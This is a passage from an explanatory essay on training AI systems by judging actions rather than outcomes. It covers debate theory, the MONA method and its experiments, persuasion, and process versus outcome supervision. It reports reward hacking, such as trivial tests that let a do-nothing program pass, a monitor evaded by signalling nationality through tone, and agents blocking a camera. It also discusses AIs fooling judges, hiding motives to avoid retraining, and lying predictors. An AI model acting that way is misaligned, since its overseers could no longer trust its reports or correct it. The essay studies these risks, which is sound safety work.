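The protocol also reduces the number of debates needed for training, but how much depends on ρ. With d levels, developers need roughly ρᵈ debates before the results noticeably favour honesty. For a tree with five subclaims at each of four levels, that is about 625 debates if ρ is 5, 256 if ρ is 4 and 16 if ρ is 2. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per step. This factor is 32,768 for five subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so each step can have only a few subclaims.

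The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but it constructs one using the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. Developers would still have to find an estimator by training. The main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected by changing the definition of stability. Their guarantee applies to the average over many questions, so it offers limited assurance to someone judging a single irreversible action.

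### Learning from a judge who makes mistakes

All these theorems concern how well a debater can play. In practice, a system has to learn from verdicts what the judge will accept. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models this learning as a series of rounds. In each round, the debaters see a new case, propose an answer and debate it. They learn the judge's verdict but never see the true answer.

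Let d be the number of wrong answers that the best learner can be forced to give when every verdict is right. Lechner and colleagues show that if k verdicts are wrong, then on some problems every learner gives wrong answers in proportion to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer after each round, k errors in the feedback cause about k mistakes, plus a smaller number that depends on the problem's difficulty.

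Suppose the judge gets 100 of 10,000 verdicts wrong and d is 10. With enough training, an ordinary learner's error rate would approach the judge's 1%. In debate, the number of unavoidable mistakes on the worst problems is proportional to 1,000. Lechner and colleagues have a method that keeps the average number of mistakes at or below 16,000 on any problem with that d, though this guarantees nothing here because there are only 10,000 rounds. These results concern worst cases, and nobody knows how closely real decisions resemble them. But a judge of advanced AI will certainly make some mistakes, and in debate a few of them can do disproportionate damage.

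How developers score the opponent also matters. In one of Lechner and colleagues' examples, the same question comes up in every round, and the proposer can support its answer with either of two pieces of evidence. One piece settles the question correctly. With the other, the judge believes whatever the opponent says. The proposer has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the useless evidence. If the opponent always agrees with it, the proposer then wins every round, so it has no reason to change and stays wrong.

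The usual way of scoring the opponent, by its worst case, doesn't rule out an opponent that always agrees. Every opponent loses every round against a proposer with the right answer and conclusive evidence, so all opponents get the same worst-case score. If developers instead score the opponent only on debates it could have won, it learns to disagree, and the expected total number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5.

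Lechner and colleagues also argue that cooperating debaters can sometimes learn where opposed debaters fail. They describe a problem on which cooperation leads to at most one wrong answer, while opposed debaters can be wrong half the time. But their cooperating debaters both aim to find the true answer, and developers have no direct way to reward that. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but rejected the idea because the two could agree on a consistent set of lies.

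### What the experiments measured

Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that received only a few pixels of each image. Two programs had access to the whole image, and one gave the correct digit while the other gave a wrong one. The programs took turns revealing pixels, and the judge then chose between the two digits.

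| Pixels revealed | Accuracy with random pixels | Accuracy after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% |

These results depended on making the liar name a digit at the start. If the liar could wait to see which wrong digit the judge would find most plausible, the honest program won only 59.7% of games with four pixels and 74.4% with six. The programs also had full access to the judge and could test thousands of continuations before each move, which a system facing a human judge couldn't do.

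The judge in this experiment was missing information, and the debaters could not lie about the pixels they revealed. Several later studies with language models were similar. Khan and colleagues (2024), for example, gave the debaters information that the judge didn't have. An honest debater can greatly help a judge who lacks a text by quoting the right sentence from it, but more quotation may not help a judge who has the whole text and can't follow the reasoning. Kenton and colleagues (2024) came closer to this second situation by using debaters that were more capable than the judge or had extra room to reason.

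A judge of AI proposals will often have both problems. In the hospital, a quotation from the care homes' contracts could supply a missing fact, but there may be no document that explains why C's combination of timings and calls should work.

The early studies usually compared debate with an adviser who argued for a randomly chosen answer. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) that this comparison unfairly favors debate, because the lone adviser argues for the wrong answer half of the time, while a judge who hears a debate always hears a case for the right one. Accuracy alone can also mislead. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which side to argue, it chose the right answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who believed everything it said would have been very accurate without providing any oversight.

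Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore measured how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. They used 100 school mathematics problems, each with one right answer and one plausible wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini judged debates between more capable models, some of which had a calculator. Their scale has a maximum of 2, and a score of 0 means that arguing for the truth brings no advantage.

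| What the judge hears | Advantage of arguing for the truth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.24 |
| One argument for one side | 1.23 |
| One side, with a chance to ask questions | 0.28–0.37 |
| A debate | 1.37–1.42 |

When a judge decides alone or after both sides speak at once, the score equals 4p − 2, where p is the average probability the judge assigns to the right answer. The judge therefore assigned the right answer an average probability of about 81% without help and 85–86% after these debates. The judge had the full text of every problem, so the debates helped with a lack of skill rather than a lack of information. The improvement is much smaller than the one on the digits, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much the kind of handicap matters. With only 100 questions, part of the difference may also be due to chance.

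Letting the judge question a single adviser was by far the worst arrangement. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. If that holds for other judges, asking an AI to explain and defend its own plan in private could be worse than not asking it at all. Adding an opponent seems to matter more than lengthening the conversation, since four-turn debates did about as well as two-turn ones. But the problems were fairly simple, and extra turns might help more on harder ones.

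Debate will have to keep working as AI systems become more capable than their judges. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led to more truthful answers. The benchmark had a similar result in all four versions of debate, where models that were better at persuading the judge also gained more from arguing for the truth. But the comparison covered only five combinations of model and calculator, all with the same weak judge. It doesn't show what would happen if the debaters were much more capable than the judge, or if they had trained for a long time to win.

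The digits, the physics questions and the school mathematics problems all had right answers that the experimenters knew. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say that their method could cover actions if somebody gave each possible action a value. In the hospital, that would mean finding out what happened to every patient under each protocol, then testing whether an AI that proposed B would have done better in front of the judge than one that proposed C. They also recommend checking the worst result as well as the average, because a single piece of unsafe code that gets past the judge could let an AI escape its developers' control.

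## Which dangers the arrangement removes and which remain

The arrangement is meant to prevent multi-step plans that score well because an early step corrupts a later measurement. Training on results can teach a system to carry out such plans, but training on action feedback should not, even if the judge never notices the corruption. Even with good help, a judge will still approve some actions that turn out badly, though the safety case doesn't depend on catching all of them.

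### Why tampering stops paying

Training makes a system more likely to do whatever earned it reward. In this arrangement, someone judges each action before seeing its results, and that judgement determines the reward. A plan whose only advantage comes from corrupting later measurements therefore gets no extra reward, so training doesn't push the system towards it.

Suppose the SmartVault's AI can spend the morning either checking the locks or rewiring the camera to play a recording. The judge thinks the rewiring is odd but harmless, and rates it slightly lower than checking the locks. That night a robber comes, and people rate the footage.

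| Morning's action | Judge's rating | Average reward for the night's footage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the locks | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Rewire the camera | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the morning's action with everything that followed, so rewiring the camera scores 1.6, checking the locks scores 1.2, and the AI learns to rewire the camera. Under training on the judge's rating alone, checking the locks scores 0.7 and rewiring the camera scores 0.6, so the AI learns to check the locks without the judge having to work out what the rewiring was for.

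Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this argument into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval: training looks only one step ahead, and the judge supplies the foresight. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward for the action itself, r₂ and r₃ are rewards for later steps, and γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA maximises only

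rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is any immediate reward and rᴬ is the judge's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives a system an incentive to control every later state and reward, while MONA gives it an incentive to control only the immediate effect and reward of its action. A system trained with MONA might therefore know how to rewire the camera but gain nothing by doing it.

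They also imagine an AI that learns to make money using a computer and discovers ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code in its outgoing messages. If developers use the scanner's alarms as a penalty in ordinary training, the AI may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA it has no reason to learn this, because even a judge who has never thought about scanners sees no benefit in compressing the code.

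### The MONA experiments

MONA has no separate outcome predictors, so its experiments test only the part of the arrangement in which a judge rates actions. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial environments, each with a built-in way to cheat. Both methods used the same rewards, including the ratings of individual steps. The only difference was whether training passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

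In one environment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, and earned reward when the program passed the tests. Another model rated the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, Gemini answered a sorting problem with ten copies of the same test, which used a list that was already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA earned less training reward but did much better on separate tests that the model had not written.

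In another environment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. It was meant to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The experimenters built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With ordinary training, the model scored well above 0.4. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and the monitor almost never detected this. With MONA, the score stayed at about 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to the decisions.

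The last environment is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then score twice.

| Camera environment | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

These figures come from an outside follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026). Heath took them from data DeepMind had released and did not retrain the networks, so they confirm the original report but are not an independent replication. Outsiders would also struggle to repeat the two language-model experiments exactly, because DeepMind has kept some training details private.

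MONA did so well on the grid partly because its judge was perfect. The experimenters computed the approval from a policy that already did the task properly. Heath replaced this judge with two small models trained on examples, one estimating the chance of intended behaviour and the other the chance of cheating. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. An agent that can barely do the task has little chance to cheat, so this result is almost no evidence about safety with an imperfect judge. Training was also short, at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original.

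In the original experiments, adding random errors to the perfect approval made the agent worse at the task. The agent could make up for this by optimising over more steps, and some settings gave good performance without cheating even when the errors were large. But very noisy approval led to more cheating than no approval.

On AXRP, David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, said the team had hoped to produce very realistic demonstrations but had not managed to. The experiments show convincingly that passing later rewards back to earlier actions can cause cheating that does not occur when the same ratings are used one step at a time. They are much weaker evidence of how often this would matter in a real product.

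The coding result also shows that "nothing extra" is weaker than it sounds. AXRP host Daniel Filan pointed out that a judge who checked only correctness would rate ten trivial tests as highly as ten thorough ones. Lindner agreed that training would then favor neither. He thought the model that rated the tests probably scored thorough ones slightly higher, despite its instructions, and said the team had never tried rewarding correctness alone. He expects human judges to have similar preferences, because preparations for cheating usually look strange. That is plausible for rewiring a camera, but less so for a step that also has an ordinary use, such as storing a copy of last week's footage.

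### When results leak back into the ratings

Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows that the protection is easily lost. In the loan environment, instead of rating each summary, they showed it to a fixed copy of the model and scored it by whether the copy made the right decision. Training still optimized only one step ahead, but the system again learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the copy detected the signal.

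They rank ways of producing approval by how much each depends on outcomes. At the safe end, judges ask whether an action would help if they had to finish the job themselves. At the other end, judges wait for the real result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning again. In between, a judge might consult a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly forecast a high reward, and the judge would then approve the summary without knowing why it would do well.

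In Filan's analysis on AXRP, a judge who doesn't foresee a trick's benefit has no reason to reward it, and a judge who sees both the benefit and the trick will reject it. The danger comes from a judge who sees the benefit but not the trick. Lindner thought this combination fairly unlikely for a person thinking unaided, but agreed that a prediction market could produce it. This is a serious problem for the arrangement, because outcome predictors are stronger forecasters of the same kind. They show the judge the benefit every time, so amplification or debate has to reveal the trick.

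The vault example shows how much weight a forecast can safely have. Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts the reward for the night's footage, and the judge gives that forecast a weight of w and their own opinion a weight of 1 − w. The ratings become

locks: 0.7(1 − w) + 0.5w
rewiring: 0.6(1 − w) + 1.0w.

Rewiring gets the higher rating when w exceeds 1/6. If the judge found the rewiring more suspicious and rated it 0.2, w could rise to 1/2 before that happened. The numbers are invented, but they show why a surprisingly good forecast should be questioned before it raises a rating.

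Judges imagine the future even without a predictor. Filan recounted an objection from Richard Ngo, who wrote about this kind of training in 2020. In it, an AI is writing a book, and a judge rates the first paragraph by imagining how the book will turn out. If the judge imagines a bestseller but fails to see that it will be propaganda for AI, the rating rewards the start of a long manipulative plan. Lindner accepted that such a plan could get the best possible ratings, but doubted that training would find it through small improvements. Filan replied with the example of an AI that accidentally makes a mildly intoxicating chemical. The judge foresees feeling good and approving of the chemical, so approves now, and training leads to stronger versions. Lindner replied only that he thought such cases were unlikely.

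Developers can also select for outcomes without meaning to. Suppose a company trains ten policies on action feedback alone, runs each for a month and keeps the one with the best figures. This is a small search over measured results. If one policy in 1,000 falsifies its figures, as in the earlier example, a given ten will rarely include one. But a company that tries ten new policies every month for ten years will test 1,200, and the chance that at least one falsifies its figures is about 70%. The company will probably keep such a policy, because its falsified figures are likely to be the best that month.

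Falsified readings can also affect how judges are selected and what they learn. A manager who promotes the judges whose approved projects had the best measured results may be promoting people who are easy to fool. Judges who learn from experience will learn the wrong lesson if the readings they learn from are falsified.

A complete ban on learning from results would prevent anyone from correcting a bad predictor or a foolish judge. A more practical rule would let poor results trigger an investigation, but require judges to understand why a result was good before they approve similar actions. Developers could also choose between policies using expensive checks that played no part in training, such as the hospital's phone calls to patients. These precautions slow the leak but don't stop it, and a company under pressure to improve its figures will be tempted to skip them.

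### Convincing the judge

The one obvious incentive MONA leaves the system is to raise its current rating. Farquhar and colleagues say their method cannot prevent the system from fooling the judge with a single action. In the coding environment, the model sometimes wrote programs that just listed the expected answer to each test, and the experimenters discouraged this by penalizing long programs.

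Chatbots have the same incentive because developers commonly train them on people's ratings of individual responses. On AXRP, Lindner described this training as already a kind of MONA. One result is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 paper by Wen and colleagues that Farquhar and colleagues cite, found that training on human approval made models better at convincing people with limited time that an answer was right, without making the answers right more often.

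*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how persuasive current systems can be. In four experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems competed with human persuaders in written conversations. The people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a neutral chat, they moved people 8.3 points towards the position they were arguing for. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

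The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of material they produce. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human speed and length, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and listeners were hardly more likely to feel that a persuader had lied when more of its claims were false.

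A trained judge of hospital protocols should resist persuasion better than a survey participant chatting about politics. The judge can check claims, ask an outcome predictor and take a day to think. In a debate, an equally fast opponent also looks for errors, whereas the survey participants heard only one side. But the systems in these experiments were only following instructions to persuade. A system that received thousands of ratings from the same judge could also learn that judge's weaknesses.

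Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading helps little in training, where a mistaken rating changes the system as soon as the judge gives it. But it suggests that judges should revisit a sample of old approvals, preferably without rereading the original arguments for them.

A limit on how much a proposer may write is easy to apply and some evidence supports it, but it also removes true information. It would be harder to apply to a plan that needs a long explanation. Debate is a better remedy if the opponent can find the false claims, but sometimes the opponent can't because the argument is obfuscated. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that letting a system explain its action can make the judge easier to fool. Amplification and debate both depend on explanations, so the arrangement can't avoid this risk.

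One might still prefer this failure to the one in the vault, because a system that has learned to oversell its proposals has at least not learned to seize the camera. The difference matters most while judges can recognise the really dangerous proposals however well the system presents them, because a system that can persuade its judge of anything can also persuade the judge to give it the camera.

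### Good behaviour with other motives

Judges rate what a system does, so two policies that propose the same actions get the same ratings. One might propose them because it has learned to do what judges find sensible, while the other might have its own aims and behave well to avoid being retrained. Training shapes the system in either case, so we can't infer from that premise which policy it will produce.

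A policy could develop long-term aims even though training optimizes only one step ahead. To predict what a hospital's judge will approve, the policy needs some idea of what the judge hopes to achieve, such as fewer readmissions. Suppose it comes to pursue fewer recorded readmissions for their own sake. For years this might only improve its ratings, since good protocols usually lower the number. Nothing in training would push against the aim until the policy saw a way to lower the number that the judge would have rejected with full understanding. If the policy then took an irreversible action, a low rating afterwards would not undo it.

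Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method only removes an incentive. A model that has gained a lasting character from other training may pursue tricks that the ratings never encouraged.

Some evidence suggests that MONA can remove bad habits. In the camera environment, Farquhar and colleagues used MONA to train an agent that always cheated, and it learned to do the task properly in about as many steps as an agent trained from scratch. But that agent cheated openly, so it lost reward for cheating. An agent that cheated only when its actions were certain to go unrated would have lost none. The experiments did not test this, and a small network on a grid could hardly have formed such a plan.

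Asking a system for its reasons may not expose its motives either. In one run of the loan experiment, the experimenters accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so ordinary training rewarded the model for mentioning nationality in its summary. The model still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone. The experimenters think it was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. A written explanation can therefore omit what drives a decision even when nobody punishes the system for disclosing it.

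An outcome predictor could have hidden motives too. If it forecast 10,000 ordinary results correctly and lied about one action that would give it more influence, its record would look excellent. A second predictor competing with it should expose the lie, unless both have the same aim. Restricting predictions to clearly defined, measurable outcomes leaves fewer chances to lie unnoticed. Probes might help, although results so far are mixed.

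The other main safeguard is to keep the judge involved after training. If a person or a full amplification tree reviews every important action before it happens, a badly motivated policy still has to get each one approved. Developers who instead train a policy on ratings and then let it act alone are relying on it to behave the same way when nobody is checking. Action feedback makes one cause of misbehaviour less likely in both cases, but only continued review limits what a policy with other motives can do.

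### Harmless steps that add up

In the vault, fitting a new camera cable, installing software for remote maintenance and keeping old footage for longer each sound reasonable. Together they let the AI show the owner last week's footage of the diamond in place of the live picture. Under MONA, a system gains nothing by planning such a series, since no step is rewarded more for making the next one possible. The series could still come about by chance, or because a system with other goals arranged it.

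Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that looking fewer steps ahead rules out any particular class of cheating, because a system may learn the first half of a trick for unrelated reasons and then learn the second. They consider this much less dangerous than deliberate planning, since elaborate strategies that look good and turn out bad are hard to find by luck. Their argument seems right for elaborate fraud but is less reassuring about gradual changes, such as a hospital making its admission rules a little stricter every month, where no single change looks serious and nobody intends the result.

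Judges can reduce the danger by rating each action together with the record of earlier ones. They can't check every combination, since 100 past actions contain 161,700 sets of three, but they can ask what the system can do now that it couldn't do a month ago, and whether anyone meant to allow it. In the vault, judges who asked this would probably discover before a robber arrived that the system could replay old footage.

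The size of a step also matters. On AXRP, Lindner recommended the longest step in which a system could not cause a catastrophe or set up something that people could not undo. That length depends on how many actions the system needs to cheat. In a modified version of the camera environment, where the agent needed three boxes instead of one to block the camera, the experimenters could let it optimise over more steps before it began to cheat. They knew how many boxes it needed, but someone supervising a system much more capable than themselves would have to guess. Farquhar and colleagues say that keeping the steps short enough could then be a severe constraint.

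## Whether the approach can match systems trained on outcomes

Short steps and sceptical judges make cheating less profitable, but they may also make a system less useful. According to the competitiveness objection, developers who leave the choice to judges will lose to developers who search over predicted results. The objection has three premises:

1. Some actions are good for reasons that no judge can follow, even with the best assistance.
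2. A search over predicted results finds those actions.
3. The gain is large enough that somebody will run the search.

The hospital faces this problem if protocol C really works. Its judge approves B, while a rival that trusts the forecast adopts C and has 50 fewer readmissions per 1,000 patients. The objection depends on all three premises. For example, if searches mostly found tricks, the rival's patients would do worse, however good its figures looked.

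### Good actions that nobody can explain

Board games supply the clearest examples. In a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won a game after playing a move that professional commentators first took for a mistake. A judge who rated moves by what strong players consider sensible would have given that move a low rating.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that developers can optimise the layout of a computer chip by measuring its area and power consumption, but rating each design step would take detailed expert knowledge. The researchers conclude that process-based training can be competitive in general only if people come to understand more, perhaps through amplification or debate.

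In both examples, a good measurement is available quickly and is hard to fake. The examples show that people can fail to recognise a good action, but not how often this happens when the measurement is slower or easier to fake.

One critic of training on approval expects it to lose much more than a few brilliant moves. An AI might spend eight months looking for a cheaper battery material and then propose repeating one test at a lower temperature. If its training rewarded only how good each step looked to a judge, the judge has to supply all the direction, which means recognising this test as better than a thousand others that look much like it. But the judge lacks the eight months of results and failed guesses that the AI can draw on. The critic expects such a project to go worse than if the judge had run it alone, unless each review comes close to redoing the work so far. The problem is especially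 bad for steps that only gather information, because their value depends on what the investigator has yet to work out.

The reviews could take a long time. As an invented example, suppose the project has 500 steps, and reviewing any step takes one minute for each step up to and including it. Reviewing all of them would take about 2,090 hours, or about a year of full-time work. Training can use a sample, though, and reviewing 20 steps picked at random would take about 84 hours on average.

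Amplification could reduce this further by dividing the reading among assistants. Judges could also rate longer stretches of work. For example, the AI might experiment for a week in a sealed laboratory, free to follow hunches, and then submit one proposal for approval. This would restore some of the freedom that the critic thinks the AI needs, but training could also reward tricks over a longer period.

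In 2023, the critic thought the loss might be zero or even negative for the systems of the time, which were not very good at working things out for themselves. The prediction of a very large loss was about systems close to transformative AI. It came from reasoning about imagined projects, so it shows where the difficulties would arise but not how large they would be.

### From human solutions to checked answers

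Mathematics allows a direct comparison, because people can grade either the final answer or the steps that lead to it. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made this comparison on school word problems. They trained one model on its own attempts that had reached the right answer, and another to imitate solutions written by people. Each model then made 96 attempts at every test problem, and the final answer was selected by either a majority vote or a separate scoring model.

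| What the model learned from | How the answer was chosen | Wrong final answer | Faulty step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right final answers | Scorer trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Scorer trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Scorer trained on marked steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

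Training on final answers produced almost as many correct answers as training on written solutions. It needed far less human work, because people supplied answers of a few characters instead of solutions of hundreds of words and symbols. However, it also led to more bad reasoning. One model correctly calculated that a man who changes his face mask six times a day uses 12 masks in two days, but explained that "there are 2 days in a day".

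The figures for faulty steps are rough because they come from only 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if a fault counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

The best results came from combining the two kinds of feedback. A model trained first to imitate people and then against the scorer built from final answers got 12.7% of answers wrong, and 3.4% of its correct answers had faulty steps. Although the scorer was trained without step labels, its judgments agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the scorer than working out the answer.

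In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers also discourages bad steps. This may not hold elsewhere. When users rate a service, for example, manipulating them may be the easiest way to get a good score.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers spread quickly from late 2024, and it changed the comparison. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes its version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). An early model, R1-Zero, skipped human solutions altogether, because its developers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what it could discover. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program checked them. Each answer then received the score

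A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16 rewards. If four answers earn 1 and twelve earn 0, each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the whole text of a high-scoring answer more likely, including any odd reasoning it contains.

On a 2024 American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average human competitor. This is strong evidence that selecting on results can find good methods that nobody demonstrated. The evidence applies to problems whose answers can be checked reliably, which makes ways to game the check relatively rare.

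DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual reasoning steps and gave up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises its reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to tell whether an intermediate step is right. If a model judges the steps, the system in training learns to exploit it, and developers then have to use more computation to retrain that model.

This failure is limited evidence against the proposal. DeepSeek also avoided learned scorers of final answers on reasoning tasks for the same reason, so much of the trouble came from using a model as the grader. In addition, the steps being judged were lines of working rather than actions. A judge may be able to tell whether a hospital should move frail patients to care homes even if they can't tell whether the ninth line of a proof is promising.

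Making reasoning readable seems to take extra work. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese and was hard to follow, so DeepSeek started again with thousands of examples of more natural reasoning.

| Test | R1-Zero | After the readable examples | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American competition | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese olympiad | 88.1% | 58.0% | 78.8% |

DeepSeek blames the initial drop on having too few examples. Later training made up the loss on one test but only part of it on the other. A separate reward for keeping to one language also made the model slightly worse at its tasks.

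### When no program can check the answer

DeepSeek had no program that could check whether an answer to a general question was good, so it trained a scorer on 66,000 pairs of answers in which an earlier model had marked the better one. It used this kind of score in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because longer use could lead the model being trained to exploit the scorer. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, extending pure reinforcement learning to tasks without a reliable check is an open problem.

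Developers have since turned to rubrics, lists of criteria that a model checks one by one. A rubric for a discharge plan might give two points for naming the nurse who will visit and three for stating where the patient should go after a relapse. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that checking an answer against a known one is a special case, a rubric whose only criterion is that the two match.

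*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a language model trained with several of these methods in one run. Fixed rules checked logic and code, and a model checked answers in science and mathematics. For tasks with no right answer, another model compared each response with a fixed reference. A model with a rubric judged research reports, marking each criterion as fully, partly or not satisfied.

Rubrics seem to work well enough for developers to want them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which combining rubrics with checkable answers worked better than using either alone. In other work it covers, rubrics penalised faulty steps in mathematics that checking only the final answer would have missed. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports that training on expert-written rubrics improved performance substantially with modest amounts of data,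 and that the improvements carried over to other tasks. Models had plenty of room to improve, since the best one it tested met every criterion on only 40.4% of 75 difficult prompts.

The model that applies the rubric is the weak point. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that training with rubrics depends heavily on that model's quality.

Grading reports with rubrics resembles the proposal in that nobody waits to see what happens when a reader acts on the report. But if the judge sees only the finished report, training applies the final rating to every earlier step, even one that planted a false source for the report to cite. Under MONA, the judge would rate that step by itself. The spread of rubrics therefore shows that judgement can be a practical training signal, but it doesn't show that judging each action separately would be practical for developers.

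### Decisions with no results to learn from

Systems trained on outcomes may perform worse than this approach on some questions. Many of the most important decisions, such as how to govern AI, have results that arrive too late to train on.

Ought expects training on outcomes to make AI good at predicting consequences 30 minutes away, but much worse at predicting those 30 years away. People already answer some questions without outcomes to learn from. For example, archaeologists estimate the age of the first stone tools from magnetic traces in the surrounding sediment, and they trust the date for the same reason that engineers trusted the space telescope.

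A developer who prefers to train on outcomes could respond in two ways. They could train on an early sign of the distant result, such as a school's test scores instead of its pupils' later lives. This brings back the problem of how closely the measure tracks the goal, because a powerful search will find ways to raise the scores without helping the pupils. Or they could train a system to reason well on mathematics and code, where answers can be checked, and then ask it about policy. This may work if the skill carries over to questions whose answers nobody can check.

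Even then, somebody has to decide which of the system's policy proposals to adopt before their results can be measured. People would have to judge the reasons for each proposal in advance, as the approach recommends. The developer's advantage would be a better source of suggestions. A cautious developer could use a similar source, as long as the judge kept in mind that training might also have taught it to make proposals look better than they are.

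On long-range questions, judging actions in advance may well be more capable as well as safer than training on outcomes, mainly because systems trained on outcomes lack data for these questions. The case would be stronger if someone had shown that assisted judges make good 30-year decisions, but testing that directly would take 30 years.

### The pull towards the overall metric

Developers may still drift towards outcome training on questions where results are available. Ought calls outcome training an attractor, meaning that systems tend to move towards it and stay there.

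Suppose a hospital builds its planning software from separate parts, each doing a job the staff understand. One estimates how frail each patient is, another finds places in care homes, and a third schedules visits. Then someone notices that adjusting all the parts together reduces recorded readmissions. The adjustment turns the frailty score from an estimate of frailty into whatever number leads the other parts to produce the fewest recorded readmissions. The staff can't easily go back, because restoring the score's old meaning would increase recorded readmissions. Ought thinks developers could almost always improve a system on any single metric by adjusting its parts together like this.

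Ought hopes that process-based systems could also sustain themselves. The part that checks the reasoning behind each proposal would reject the frailty adjustment because it would make the score meaningless. Ought admits that this self-sustaining tendency is weaker. It works only inside a single system and needs a fairly clear line between parts with a definite role and parts without one.

A reader commenting on the essay asked why anyone would install such a checker. The people maintaining the system would be under strong pressure to optimise all of it for the metric, and they could leave the checker out. This objection seems right, because a system will enforce a rule on itself only as long as its owners want it to.

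The same reader thought cost was a better reason to expect systems to keep separate parts. A company building a robotic arm could train one network to turn camera images directly into movements, or it could buy a general vision network and a general movement network and connect them. Buying would probably be much cheaper, because many customers would share the cost of training each network. The company might also worry that a system tuned to one metric would behave unpredictably in new conditions. These commercial motives don't depend on anyone caring about AI safety. But the general networks may themselves be opaque and trained on outcomes, and a company that owns them can still tune the combined system.

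In 2022, Ought thought process-based systems were ahead because most software used little machine learning, and used it for small, fairly clear tasks. But it also said that DeepMind and OpenAI had better tools for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process. Reppert and colleagues predicted in 2023 that, without better infrastructure, outcome-based training would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise". DeepSeek-R1's results in mathematics fit that prediction. Rubrics have made judgement more useful for tasks whose answers can't be checked, but they are mostly used to judge finished work.

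Ought doesn't think process-based systems have to outcompete outcome-based ones everywhere. It would be fairly satisfied if, when transformative AI arrived, most systems were largely process-based, with small amounts of outcome training. It also expects that trouble with early advanced systems would persuade people to switch to process-based systems for the most dangerous uses, as long as somebody had already worked out how to build them.

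### What judgement costs

Even if judges can recognise good actions, they may be too slow. Suppose a piece of work takes w hours to do and j hours to judge, and AI makes the doing s times faster. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

(w + j) / (w/s + j).

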